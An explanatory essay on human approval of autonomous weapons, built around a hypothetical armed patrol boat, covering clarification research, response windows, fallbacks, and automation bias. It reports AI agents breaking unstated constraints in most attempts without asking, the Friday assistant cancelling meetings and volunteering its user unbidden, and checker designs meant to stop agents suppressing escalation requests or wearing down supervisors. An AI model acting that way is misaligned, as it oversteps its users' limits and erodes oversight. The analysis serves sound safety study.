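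These methods help only if the software uses them, and most AI agents start work as soon as they receive an instruction. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents notice gaps in their instructions by themselves. A language model shortened 500 real reports of software faults, removing details that a programmer would need. Another model played the user, who had the full report and could answer questions.

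In one experiment, each agent received either the full report or the shortened one, and could choose whether to ask. The instructions encouraged questions to different degrees. These are results for four of the six models when the instructions called asking critical to success:

| Model | Missed requests (shortened reports) | Needless requests (full reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 3% |
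| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 93% |

Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen asked about nothing, so neither distinguished complete reports from incomplete ones. Small changes in wording also had large effects. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask about 81 percent of the shortened reports when the instructions only allowed questions. That fell to 9 percent when it was instructed to check carefully for missing information, but it also asked needlessly about 24 percent of the full reports. DeepSeek-V2 became less likely to ask as the instructions encouraged questions more strongly. An armed force that relied on such an instruction would have to test the exact wording with the model it planned to use.

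When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions, every model solved more of the shortened problems, with relative gains of up to 74 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the performance it had with full reports. The simulated user was probably more patient and helpful than a real one, so the gains may be smaller with real users.

The models also differed in the quality of their questions. Llama asked vague ones, such as whether any workarounds existed. DeepSeek-V2 asked for technical details that the user often wouldn't know. The two Claude Sonnet models searched the program files first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 learned about as much from an average of four questions as Qwen did from six. A patrol boat could similarly check the harbour schedule before asking the port commander which ferry is due.

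Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models guided by instructions alone either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore train models by rewarding questions whose answers make the correct solution more likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that models without a signal for reducing uncertainty fall back on safe, generic questions.

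The models in Ambig-SWE are now old. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek's V4 models. They wrote 48 computer tasks in a complete form and in six defective forms, with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Constraints included which data an agent could use and which actions needed approval. Five models, each running in four different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), made 20,160 attempts in total. These are the averages for the complete form and four of the defective ones:

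| Defect in the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, agents usually failed to finish, so their users would soon have noticed that something was wrong. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as ever but broke the rules in 95 percent of attempts. They had not been given these rules, but they also seldom asked whether there were any. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the constraints were. Their figures imply that agents asked a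 question in at most about one in ten of the attempts with missing constraints.

How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6 percent of attempts, averaged over the six defective forms, while those in the other three harnesses asked in 8.5 to 10.7 percent. A force that tests a model in one harness and fields it in another may therefore find that it asks at a quite different rate.

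The experiments used office and programming tasks, not real military orders. But missing constraints are particularly dangerous in military orders, because the system can count an attack that breaks the ROE as a success. A required-field check offers some protection. The navy could make "limits on the use of force" a compulsory field in every order to the patrol boat, and have officers write "none beyond the standing rules" if they have nothing to add. The boat would then treat a blank as a mistake and ask about it, instead of taking it as permission.

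## How is the question asked in time, and what happens if no answer comes?

When a patrol boat asks an officer about a gap in its orders or a doubtful vessel, it has to ask early enough for the answer to change what happens. Its designers also have to choose a fallback, the action the boat takes if no answer arrives in time. A fallback such as moving out of the way takes time to carry out, so the officer has less time to answer.

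### Where the time goes

The response window opens only when the system sends its request, so slow detection shortens it. Within that window, the request must reach a person, who must understand the situation and decide, and the answer must get back to the system.

Take the fast boat that covers the stretch from 1,500 to 500 metres from the pier in 65 seconds. Suppose the patrol boat's radar first picks it up at 1,500 metres, and the patrol boat has to fire before it reaches 500. With invented times for each step, a request to the port commander would go like this:

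| Step | Time taken | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Software classifies the vessel as a threat | 12 s | 53 s |
| Reserve for aiming and firing | 3 s | 50 s |
| Request and video reach the commander | 2 s | 48 s |
| Commander finds the vessel on the screen and works out what it is doing | 15 s | 33 s |
| Commander decides | 10 s | 23 s |
| Answer reaches the boat | 2 s | 21 s |

The response window here is 50 seconds. A faster radio link could save at most 4 of those seconds, but a radar that detected the vessel 300 metres farther out would add about 19 seconds.

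The time a person needs to grasp the situation depends partly on the message. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) models the human and the machine as two decision loops that may run at very different speeds. Its invented example is an AI system that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. The failures it lists include recommendations that the controller can't understand in time and recommendations that keep changing. After a few such experiences, the controller may start ignoring the system or accepting its advice without understanding it. A patrol boat that revised its request every two seconds could make the commander start reading again each time, so it should keep the request fixed unless something important changes.

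### Asking before the trigger is met

The patrol boat needs approval before it goes within 100 metres of a vessel with people aboard. If it asks only at 100 metres, it will probably break the rule while the officer is still reading the request. It therefore has to ask when it predicts that it will come that close.

Ships' captains already use a forecast of this kind when they set a limit on the closest point of approach. Let **r** be the other vessel's position relative to the boat, and **v** its relative velocity. If both hold course and speed, they will be closest after

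*t*\* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between them will then be |**r** + *t*\***v**|. For example, suppose a vessel is 600 metres to the west and 50 metres to the north, and is moving east at 10 metres a second relative to the boat. It will be closest after 60 seconds, at 50 metres, and will cross the 100-metre limit after about 51. The boat has those 51 seconds to get an answer or move away.

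The system can more easily forecast triggers that concern its own actions, because it can look ahead in its plan. For example, a boat whose route will cross the port boundary in ten minutes can ask for approval now.

Forecasts get worse the further ahead they look, so asking earlier produces more needless requests. How much earlier is worthwhile depends on how fast people answer. Suppose the watch officer takes 20 seconds on average, and his answering times follow an exponential distribution, in which he is equally likely to answer in any given second if he hasn't answered already. The chance of an answer within *t* seconds is then 1 − e^(−*t*/20):

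| Notice given | Chance of an answer in time |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 39% |
| 20 seconds | 63% |
| 40 seconds | 86% |
| 60 seconds | 95% |
| 92 seconds | 99% |

If a system waits only as long as the average answering time, more than a third of its requests will get no answer in time. If two officers have to approve one after the other, each with the same average answering time, both approvals will arrive within 60 seconds only 80 percent of the time.

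Suppose five vessels a morning will enter the closed water around the pier. Looking 60 seconds ahead, the boat predicts that 25 will, including those five. Looking 20 seconds ahead, it predicts eight, including the same five. If it asks 60 seconds ahead, the officer gets 20 needless requests a morning, and the boat lacks an answer about one real intruder every four mornings. If it asks 20 seconds ahead, the officer gets only three needless requests, but the boat lacks an answer about nearly two real intruders every morning.

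The patrol boat's rule card also limits how early the boat can ask. An approval to fire lapses after a minute, so it is useless if the commander gives it 90 seconds before the vessel comes into range. The navy could make approvals last longer, but the situation would then have more time to change after the commander decides. It would be better for the boat to send an early notice with the video, so that the commander can start to grasp the situation, and then send the request when the forecast is firmer.

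The exponential distribution is convenient but unrealistic in two ways. It allows for answers within a fraction of a second, before anyone could have looked at the screen. It also keeps the expected further wait at 20 seconds even after a minute of silence, although in practice silence is evidence that the link has failed or the officer has left his desk. If the chance of that is 10 percent when the boat sends the request, it rises to about 69 percent after a minute without an answer, and by then the boat should stop relying on a reply.

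### Who holds the decision, and for how long

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) developed a general method for deciding how long to wait for an answer, after a scheduling system at the University of Southern California had failed in embarrassing ways. Each member of a research group had a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user to give presentations and ordered lunch. The first version learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other people at the meeting didn't know whether to start.

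The developers then gave Friday a time limit. If the user hadn't answered after five minutes, it decided by itself. Performance improved, but in daily use the system made these mistakes:

- It cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
- It cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
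- It delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- It volunteered Tambe for a presentation that he didn't want to give, again after a time limit had expired.

In two of these cases, when the time limit expired, the decision went back to software that was still not competent to make it.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets who holds the decision, for how long, and who gets it next. They write H(5)A for a strategy that gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide. A strategy can also include an action *D* that allows more time for the decision but has a downside, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes.

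To compare strategies, they calculate each one's expected value from the quality of each party's decision, the chance of an answer at each moment and the cost of waiting. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability density of an answer at time *t*, *Q*_H and *Q*_A the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and *W*(*t*) the cost of having waited until *t*. If the agent takes the decision back at time *T*, the expected value is

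EU = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*_H(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + Pr(no answer by *T*) × [*Q*_A(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

The first term covers cases where the human answers in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide.

The order to follow "the white boat" when two are leaving in opposite directions makes a suitable example, because the patrol boat may follow a vessel without approval. Suppose the officer's choice is worth 10 points and the boat's own guess is worth 6. The officer again takes 20 seconds on average. Waiting costs little at first but more and more as the two white boats draw apart, so that the total cost after *t* seconds is 0.005*t*² points. The strategies then have these values:

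| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess at once | 6.0 |
| Wait 5 seconds, then guess | 6.8 |
| Wait 20 seconds, then guess | 7.5 |
| Wait 60 seconds, then guess | 6.6 |
| Wait until the officer answers | 6.0 |

Waiting indefinitely is no better here than not asking. If the quality of each choice stays constant, the boat should stop waiting when one more second would lose as many points as it is expected to gain. The expected gain is the chance of an answer in that second (1 in 20) times the 4 points by which the officer's choice is better, or 0.2 points. The loss from waiting reaches 0.2 points a second after 20 seconds, so the boat should stop then. If the officer had a better picture of the harbour and his choice were worth 14 points, the boat should wait 40 seconds.

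If each second of delay does the same harm and an answer is always equally likely in the next second, an agent that has asked for approval should never take the decision back from the human, because waiting is still as worthwhile as it was at the start. Taking the decision back makes sense when each second of delay does more harm than the last, as it does when an attacker approaches, or when an answer becomes less likely the longer the human is silent.

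According to Scerri and colleagues, gaining extra time helps most when the human is neither very likely nor very unlikely to answer soon. If he is about to answer, the extra time is wasted, and if he is away, it won't help. The patrol boat can gain time by warning a vessel over the loudspeaker or moving between it and the pier, neither of which needs approval.

The decision can also pass to another person. Suppose two officers each answer in 20 seconds on average when reachable, and each is unreachable 10 percent of the time, independently of the other. In 40 seconds, the boat has a 78 percent chance of getting an answer if it asks only one officer, 81 percent if it gives each of them 20 seconds in turn, and 95 percent if it asks both at once. Asking both at once interrupts two people for every request, and the navy has to decide what happens if they disagree. For permission to fire, a refusal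 from either officer should probably be enough to deny the request.

For some decisions, the sequence must never end with the machine making the decision. Friday's users could forbid it to act alone in situations they specified, such as the last five minutes before a meeting, so that it had to ask. If users have forbidden everything the agent could do in some situation, the planning software treats the situation itself as forbidden and rules out earlier actions that might lead there. A navy could use this for its patrol boat. If the boat may neither fire without approval nor let an unidentified vessel reach the pier, it has to avoid positions where those are the only choices left. It might station itself farther out, where there is more time for an answer.

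The revised system monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months in 2000, and none of the four kinds of mistake happened again. It still made errors, mostly by asking a few minutes too early. Users answered in about five minutes at their desks and an hour on a handheld device, so a single time limit could not have suited both. The evidence comes from about ten people in the group that built the system, who knew it well and were not in combat, but it does show that a fixed time limit can fail badly even in an office.

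### What automated cars have measured

The best measurements of how long people take to respond come from studies of cars that drive themselves on some roads and hand control back to the driver. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put BMW employees in a driving simulator and gave them a distracting task on a screen while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. The car ahead then swerved, revealing an accident blocking the lane, and at the same moment a tone and a symbol signalled the driver to take over. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the wreck, and half had seven.

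Drivers with five seconds' notice braked after 2.1 seconds on average and steered after 2.3. Those with seven seconds' notice braked after 3.1 seconds and steered after 3.7. People respond faster when they have less time, but Gold and colleagues found that they generally make worse decisions. Three of the 15 drivers in the five-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers did not look over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in the blind spot.

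Even with seven seconds' notice, the distracted drivers did worse than a comparison group who had been driving manually all along and got the same notice. Their manoeuvres produced about three times the acceleration. Each group had only 5 to 15 drivers after exclusions, and the difference in acceleration between the five- and seven-second groups wasn't statistically significant.

To give more notice, the car has to detect problems farther ahead. At 120 km/h, it travels about 233 metres in seven seconds. Gold and colleagues point out that the range of a car's sensors, and their ability to predict what the car can't handle, limit the time available. The patrol boat's radar has the same limits.

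People also vary a great deal in how quickly they respond. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which 26 drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control of a simulated car in non-critical conditions. Eriksson and Stanton concluded that designers should allow for this whole range rather than the average.

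In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues compared the average time drivers needed to take back control from an automated car in 129 studies. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or looking at something else, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They also took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual signal. Studies with longer average times also had more variation between drivers, so conditions that slow drivers down delay the slowest ones even more. Martens and Zhang (2020) add in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual times could be much longer than these averages, and that the analysis didn't measure how well people took over.

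UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, fixes the timing when a car asks its driver to take over. After issuing this request, called a transition demand, the car must keep driving and intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, usually braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver.

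When the car can foresee an event, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask early enough to stop in time even if nobody answers. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres during a ten-second wait and about another 160 metres while stopping, so it must ask at least 520 metres ahead. This applies the principle of asking on a forecast and includes time for the fallback.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to respond, by monitoring signs such as eye or head movements. If it can't confirm this, it warns the driver and eventually demands that he take over, even if nothing has gone wrong on the road. A patrol boat could likewise ask the watch officer to acknowledge a short message every few minutes. If he didn't, the boat could alert his deputy or move to a safer position before any trigger came up.

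### What carries over to weapons

The finding that applies best to military approvals is that response times vary between people. An armed force that bases its response window on the average time will often get no answer before the window closes, and slow answers will tend to come when officers are distracted. Practice probably helps officers too, which is a reason to send them realistic requests in training.

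These times don't apply to officers. A driver can see the road as soon as he looks up, whereas an officer ashore has to work out the scene from a video and a map. The driver in Gold's experiment had to avoid an obvious obstacle. An officer may have to decide whether a man in a boat is a fisherman or an attacker, and whether to kill him, so he will probably need longer than a driver. He may also be handling another request when this one arrives.

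The biggest difference is what the vehicle can safely do when no one answers. A car that stops in its lane with its hazard lights on may still get hit from behind, but stopping is usually much safer than driving on blind. A boat guarding a pier has no equally safe action, since stopping may let an attacker through and firing may kill a fisherman. Regulation 157 also didn't need to cover someone deliberately keeping drivers from answering in order to make their cars stop.

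### What to do with silence

Four kinds of fallback are available to the patrol boat, and each has its own danger:

| Fallback | What the patrol boat does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Stays where it is and doesn't fire | An attacker gets past |
| Withdraw | Moves away or returns to its berth | Nothing guards the pier |
| Continue with harmless tasks | Tracks, films and warns the vessel | The situation changes and the task stops being harmless |
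| Act under earlier authority | Fires if conditions that an officer approved beforehand are met | An innocent vessel meets the conditions |

A force should choose the fallback separately for each trigger. If nobody answers a request to leave the port boundary, the boat can wait at the boundary. If nobody answers a request to approach a crewed vessel, it can back off and keep filming. If nobody answers a request to fire, holding fire while continuing to track and warn seems the best of the four options, as long as the main danger is killing someone innocent.

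An aircraft can circle while it waits for an answer, but only until its fuel runs low and it has to go home. Its designers therefore need to specify a sequence of fallbacks and the time or fuel level at which the aircraft moves from one to the next.

Some fallbacks also shorten the response window. If the patrol boat needs 30 seconds to get clear of a vessel, it has to start moving 30 seconds before the vessel would come too close. An officer who had 50 seconds to answer now has 20, unless the boat asks earlier. The boat could also begin to withdraw while it waits and turn back if the officer approves, as long as withdrawing does no harm.

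An answer may arrive after the fallback has started. Suppose the commander approves a shot, but the link fails for 40 seconds and the message reaches the boat just as a different vessel crosses in front of the target. Each approval therefore needs to include which request it answers and when the commander gave it. The boat has to reject an expired approval and recheck any other approval before acting on it. It should accept a refusal however late it arrives.

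Silence must also never count as consent. In routine business, a manager may circulate a plan and go ahead unless somebody objects, but a weapon that followed this rule would treat every shot as approved if its aerial broke. If a force wants the machine to be able to fire without an answer, it should give that authority openly and in advance, and name the person who gave it.

### Authority given before the link is lost

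The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 had a lost-communications rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If the link degraded or failed, such a weapon could finish attacking targets an authorized operator had already selected, but couldn't select and engage new ones. The 2023 edition dropped the rule, which may matter less than it seems because semi-autonomous weapons are limited by definition to targets an operator has selected. For autonomous weapons, the clause on stopping or asking doesn't specifically cover a lost link.

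*Meaningful Human Command*, by the philosopher Kate Devitt, suggests that a commander should give authority in advance by signing an "advance control directive" before sending an autonomous system where nobody will be able to intervene. The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts by working through simulated scenarios. The simulations would slow down fast operations, such as cyber defence, so that people could follow each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as a months-long undersea patrol, so that people could pay attention. During the mission, the system would compare events with the scenarios in the directive and act within the limits it sets. When the link returned, the system would send the commander a record of what it had done.

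Devitt suggests that the directive should describe the system, the terrain and weather it can cope with, and the missions it may carry out. It would also set out legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, safety procedures, arrangements for recovering a damaged system, and what the system must record. The directive should cover inaction too. One of her examples is an autonomous vessel that comes near a stranded ship with citizens of its own country aboard. Helping them could reveal the vessel's position, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether it should help.

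Devitt takes the idea from advance care directives, which began in the 1970s and in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. She concedes that much evidence shows no link between these directives and the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and discussing every combination of illness and treatment in advance is very hard. War is at least as unpredictable, and the enemy tries to create situations that nobody has planned for.

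She answers that a machine can be limited to a small set of functions for which planning is possible, and that it won't reconsider the agreement. The first point is persuasive for her less controversial examples, such as robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. The second also has a drawback. A doctor who sees that a directive doesn't fit the patient can at least ask the family, but a submarine out of contact can only apply its directive or fall back on something safer. The directive therefore needs a default for events that match none of its scenarios. Her list has no separate entry for one, though it could go under safety procedures.

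Devitt also argues, by analogy with a patient's informed consent, that a commander who signed a directive with only partial information couldn't be morally responsible for what followed. A directive signed after one briefing would carry less weight than one based on long experience with the system. Meeting this standard makes directives slow to write, and a force in a hurry will be tempted to copy the last one.

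AULA, the architecture that puts signed clauses in a checker beside each AI agent, relies on the same idea. Blycha and colleagues compare the officer who signs the clauses to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. It is fair to attribute the trades to the investor because he made the decision earlier. The comparison works well for a rule such as "don't leave the port boundary", but less well for firing at people, because the investor cares about the price itself, while "fast and heading for the pier" is only a sign of what the commander cares about. Blycha and colleagues accept that clauses written in advance can omit something important, and that the checker won't restrict anything the clauses leave out.

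When the checker escalates a matter, the person deciding receives a fixed description of the proposed act. If he approves, the checker carries out only that act. The AI agent can't create, suppress or avoid these requests. If there are too many, the checker narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. These measures help prevent the agent from wearing down its supervisor. But in their discussion of how escalation can fail, Blycha and colleagues deal with people who approve too readily, and don't set a time limit for an answer or say what happens if none comes. A force that adopted AULA would have to write both into the clauses.

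They do plan for a lost link in another way, by running some clauses on dedicated hardware inside the weapon, which could still block a forbidden act when the weapon was cut off. But a commander couldn't send that hardware a new prohibition after the link failed. The safest way to withdraw authority from a weapon that may lose contact is to make the authority expire by itself. For example, the port commander could give the boat authority for ten minutes at a time and renew it while the link worked. If the link failed or he stopped renewing it, the authority would run out.

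### Self-defence and jamming

The case for letting a machine that has lost contact fire is strongest when it is under attack. The patrol boat's card forbids it to fire even then. If attackers know this, they can jam the boat's radio, tow it off and study its software. A boat that can't defend itself may also need a crewed ship to protect it, which defeats much of its purpose.

The navy accepted that drawback because nobody is aboard. A force that instead gave machines a soldier's right of self-defence would have to trust them to recognize hostile intent. The boat could also manoeuvre, sound an alarm, shut down its engine, erase its software or shoot down an incoming missile. These measures would handle most threats to the boat itself without killing anyone.

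They don't settle what the defending boat should do when the attack threatens people. If an explosive boat is heading for a pier with thirty sailors on it, and the port commander doesn't answer, holding fire could get all thirty killed. Whether the defending boat should have authority to fire depends on how often a vessel that looks like an attacker really is one, and on how the loss of the link changes that likelihood.

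Suppose holding fire costs 1 point during an innocent radio failure and 20 during a real attack. Firing under earlier authority costs 8 points during an innocent failure, because of the risk to fishermen, and 5 during an attack, because some attackers get through anyway. If *q* is the chance that a lost link means an attack, holding fire is better when

(1 − *q*) + 20*q* < 8(1 − *q*) + 5*q*

which is true when *q* is below about 32 percent. In peacetime, bad weather and faulty equipment probably cause most failures, so the boat should hold. In a war, the loss of the link might well be the first sign of a raid.

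This calculation is unreliable because the enemy can change *q*. If he knows that the boat holds fire when it loses its link, he will jam it before he attacks. If he knows that it starts firing instead, he can jam it when the fishing fleet passes at dawn, so that it kills the fishermen. Jamming lets him choose when the fallback begins, and he will know which fallback to expect if he has captured a boat or watched one for long enough. Many decoys could have much the same effect as jamming on a checker that narrows an agent's authority when there are too many requests.

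Supporters of greater autonomy conclude that a weapon shouldn't depend on a link at all, because if a force needs an answer for every shot, an enemy can easily disarm it by cutting the link. The counterargument is that if machines become free to fire when they are cut off, the enemy has an easy way to remove human control.

A force can avoid the second danger by never letting the loss of a link increase a system's authority. The boat may continue to do only what it was authorized to do before the link failed, and only until that authority expires. Human air defenders follow much the same rule when they lose contact, since the last weapons control status still binds them. If the navy wants the boat to be able to fire at explosive drones in the closed water without asking, it should grant that authority while the link works, for a stated place and time, and accept the risk even on days when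 nobody is jamming. The enemy then cannot make the boat more dangerous to bystanders by cutting the link.

An attacker can still cut the link to stop the port commander from approving a shot at a crewed vessel, and no fallback will prevent that. The navy would have to make the link harder to break or put someone who can approve the shot nearer the pier. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable to protect their link, and a boat that never goes more than a few kilometres from its berth could do the same.

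## Does asking a human produce a considered decision?

An officer can answer within the response window without thinking about the question. Requiring his approval protects a fisherman from the patrol boat's gun only if the officer has information that could show the boat is wrong, time to use it, and the willingness to refuse. Armed forces can ensure all three for a few requests a day, but this is much harder with hundreds.

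### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead to errors of omission, where an officer fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where an officer follows the system's wrong advice, for example by approving a shot at a fishing boat. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it came from a machine.

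In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 young people with some university education. The comparison group came from a nine-country survey that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their own answer.

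In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent. The AI was wrong in about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it and members of the public had an 18.2 percent chance, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

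Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would be a bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high. The study's design implies about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, close to the reported total of 516, so the total seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected the advice.

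The cadets' results are encouraging, but the test was easier than a real decision to fire. It had ten rounds, nobody's life depended on them, and each cadet chose an answer before seeing the advice. An officer who gets a request to fire sees the machine's recommendation first. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. An officer supervising a patrol boat whose requests were nearly always right would get very little practice in refusing them.

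### What a Patriot crew could check

Early on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crewmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

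The battery's crew had little time. A press report in the AI Incident Database puts the Tornado about 16 miles, or one minute's flying time, from the battery. That implies a speed of about 960 miles an hour, which seems fast for an aircraft coming in to land, so the crew may have had somewhat longer.

They also had little to check the symbol against:

- The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, and a power fault had disabled the cockpit light that should have warned its crew.
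- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code. According to SpaceWar's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown*, nobody had loaded those codes into the battery, so it couldn't have picked up that signal from any aircraft.
- Parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, as FlightGlobal reports, which restricted it to an autonomous mode, without its full links to other units. Its operators were newly trained.
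- The software used generic criteria for anti-radiation missiles. It had no data specific to Iraq that would have told the crew such an attack was unlikely, since no Iraqi aircraft were flying.

Ivor Caplin, then a British defence minister, told Parliament in a written statement that the immediate cause was misidentification by the battery "in following its self-defence rules of engagement" (Caplin 2004). He added that no single cause was to blame.

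The crew in this case made an electronic check, and it supported the machine's assessment. People often cite the case as an example of automation bias, but the crew didn't ignore evidence against the machine. A more sceptical crew would have had little more than a hunch to weigh against what seemed to be a missile about to kill them.

The missing fact about Iraqi aircraft mattered more than it may seem. Suppose the software recognizes 99 percent of real anti-radiation missiles and misidentifies one in a thousand friendly aircraft as such a missile (both figures are invented). If friendly aircraft outnumber these missiles by 10,000 to 1, about ten of every eleven missile symbols will mark friendly aircraft, and someone who sees only the symbol can't know that.

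Another Patriot killed a U.S. Navy pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). The British inquiry covered only the Tornado, so it can't show whether the same faults caused his death.

Telling crews to distrust their machines wouldn't solve the problem. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew overruled the system under extreme stress.

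### The claim of 20 seconds per target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army was using software called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. In the extract that Longreads (2024) published, one of his sources said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. The same source, whom Common Dreams identifies only as B., said officers made checks at first but later came to rely on the system. Fortune (2024) noted that the sources were unnamed and that it couldn't verify their accounts.

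The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this. It told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. In a longer statement (IDF, 2024, updated in October 2026), it added that an intelligence officer must approve each target and that an operational commander decides on each strike.

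The denial describes what the procedures require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. A rule that an analyst must examine a target independently doesn't set how long the examination must take. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The 20-second figure therefore remains one anonymous officer's account of his own work. Records of when each analyst opened and approved a file would show how long the reviews took.

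If the claim is true, the content of the check is as worrying as its length. According to Fortune, the sources said that the list once held as many as 37,000 people and that intelligence officers knew the system was only 90 percent accurate. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that the target was male would catch the women among them but none of the men.

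RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that such hurried reviews, if they happened, were probably due to automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and analysts' fatigue. Pressure to approve many targets exists outside Israel too. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts, whereas three people could review them all at 20 seconds each.

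### How requests queue

A force that runs many vehicles with few officers has the same problem. Suppose one officer needs 15 seconds for each request and serves 20 vehicles that each send 12 requests an hour. Answering all 240 requests takes the full hour. With ten vehicles, it takes half an hour.

Being busy half the time sounds comfortable, but requests don't arrive evenly spaced. In the simplest queueing model, they arrive at random, the officer takes them in order, and his answering times follow an exponential distribution. If *s* is the average time he spends on a request and ρ is the share of his time that requests take up, the average time from sending a request to getting an answer is

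*W* = *s* / (1 − ρ)

With ten vehicles, that is 15 / 0.5, or 30 seconds, half of it spent waiting for him to finish earlier requests. The chance that an answer takes longer than *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/*W*). If the vehicle needs its answer within 50 seconds, the model gives these results:

| Vehicles | Officer busy | Average time to an answer | Answers that take over 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
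| 5 | 25% | 20 s | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 30 s | 19% |
| 15 | 75% | 60 s | 43% |
| 18 | 90% | 150 s | 72% |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

Going from 15 to 18 vehicles increases the work by a fifth, but the average answer takes two and a half times as long.

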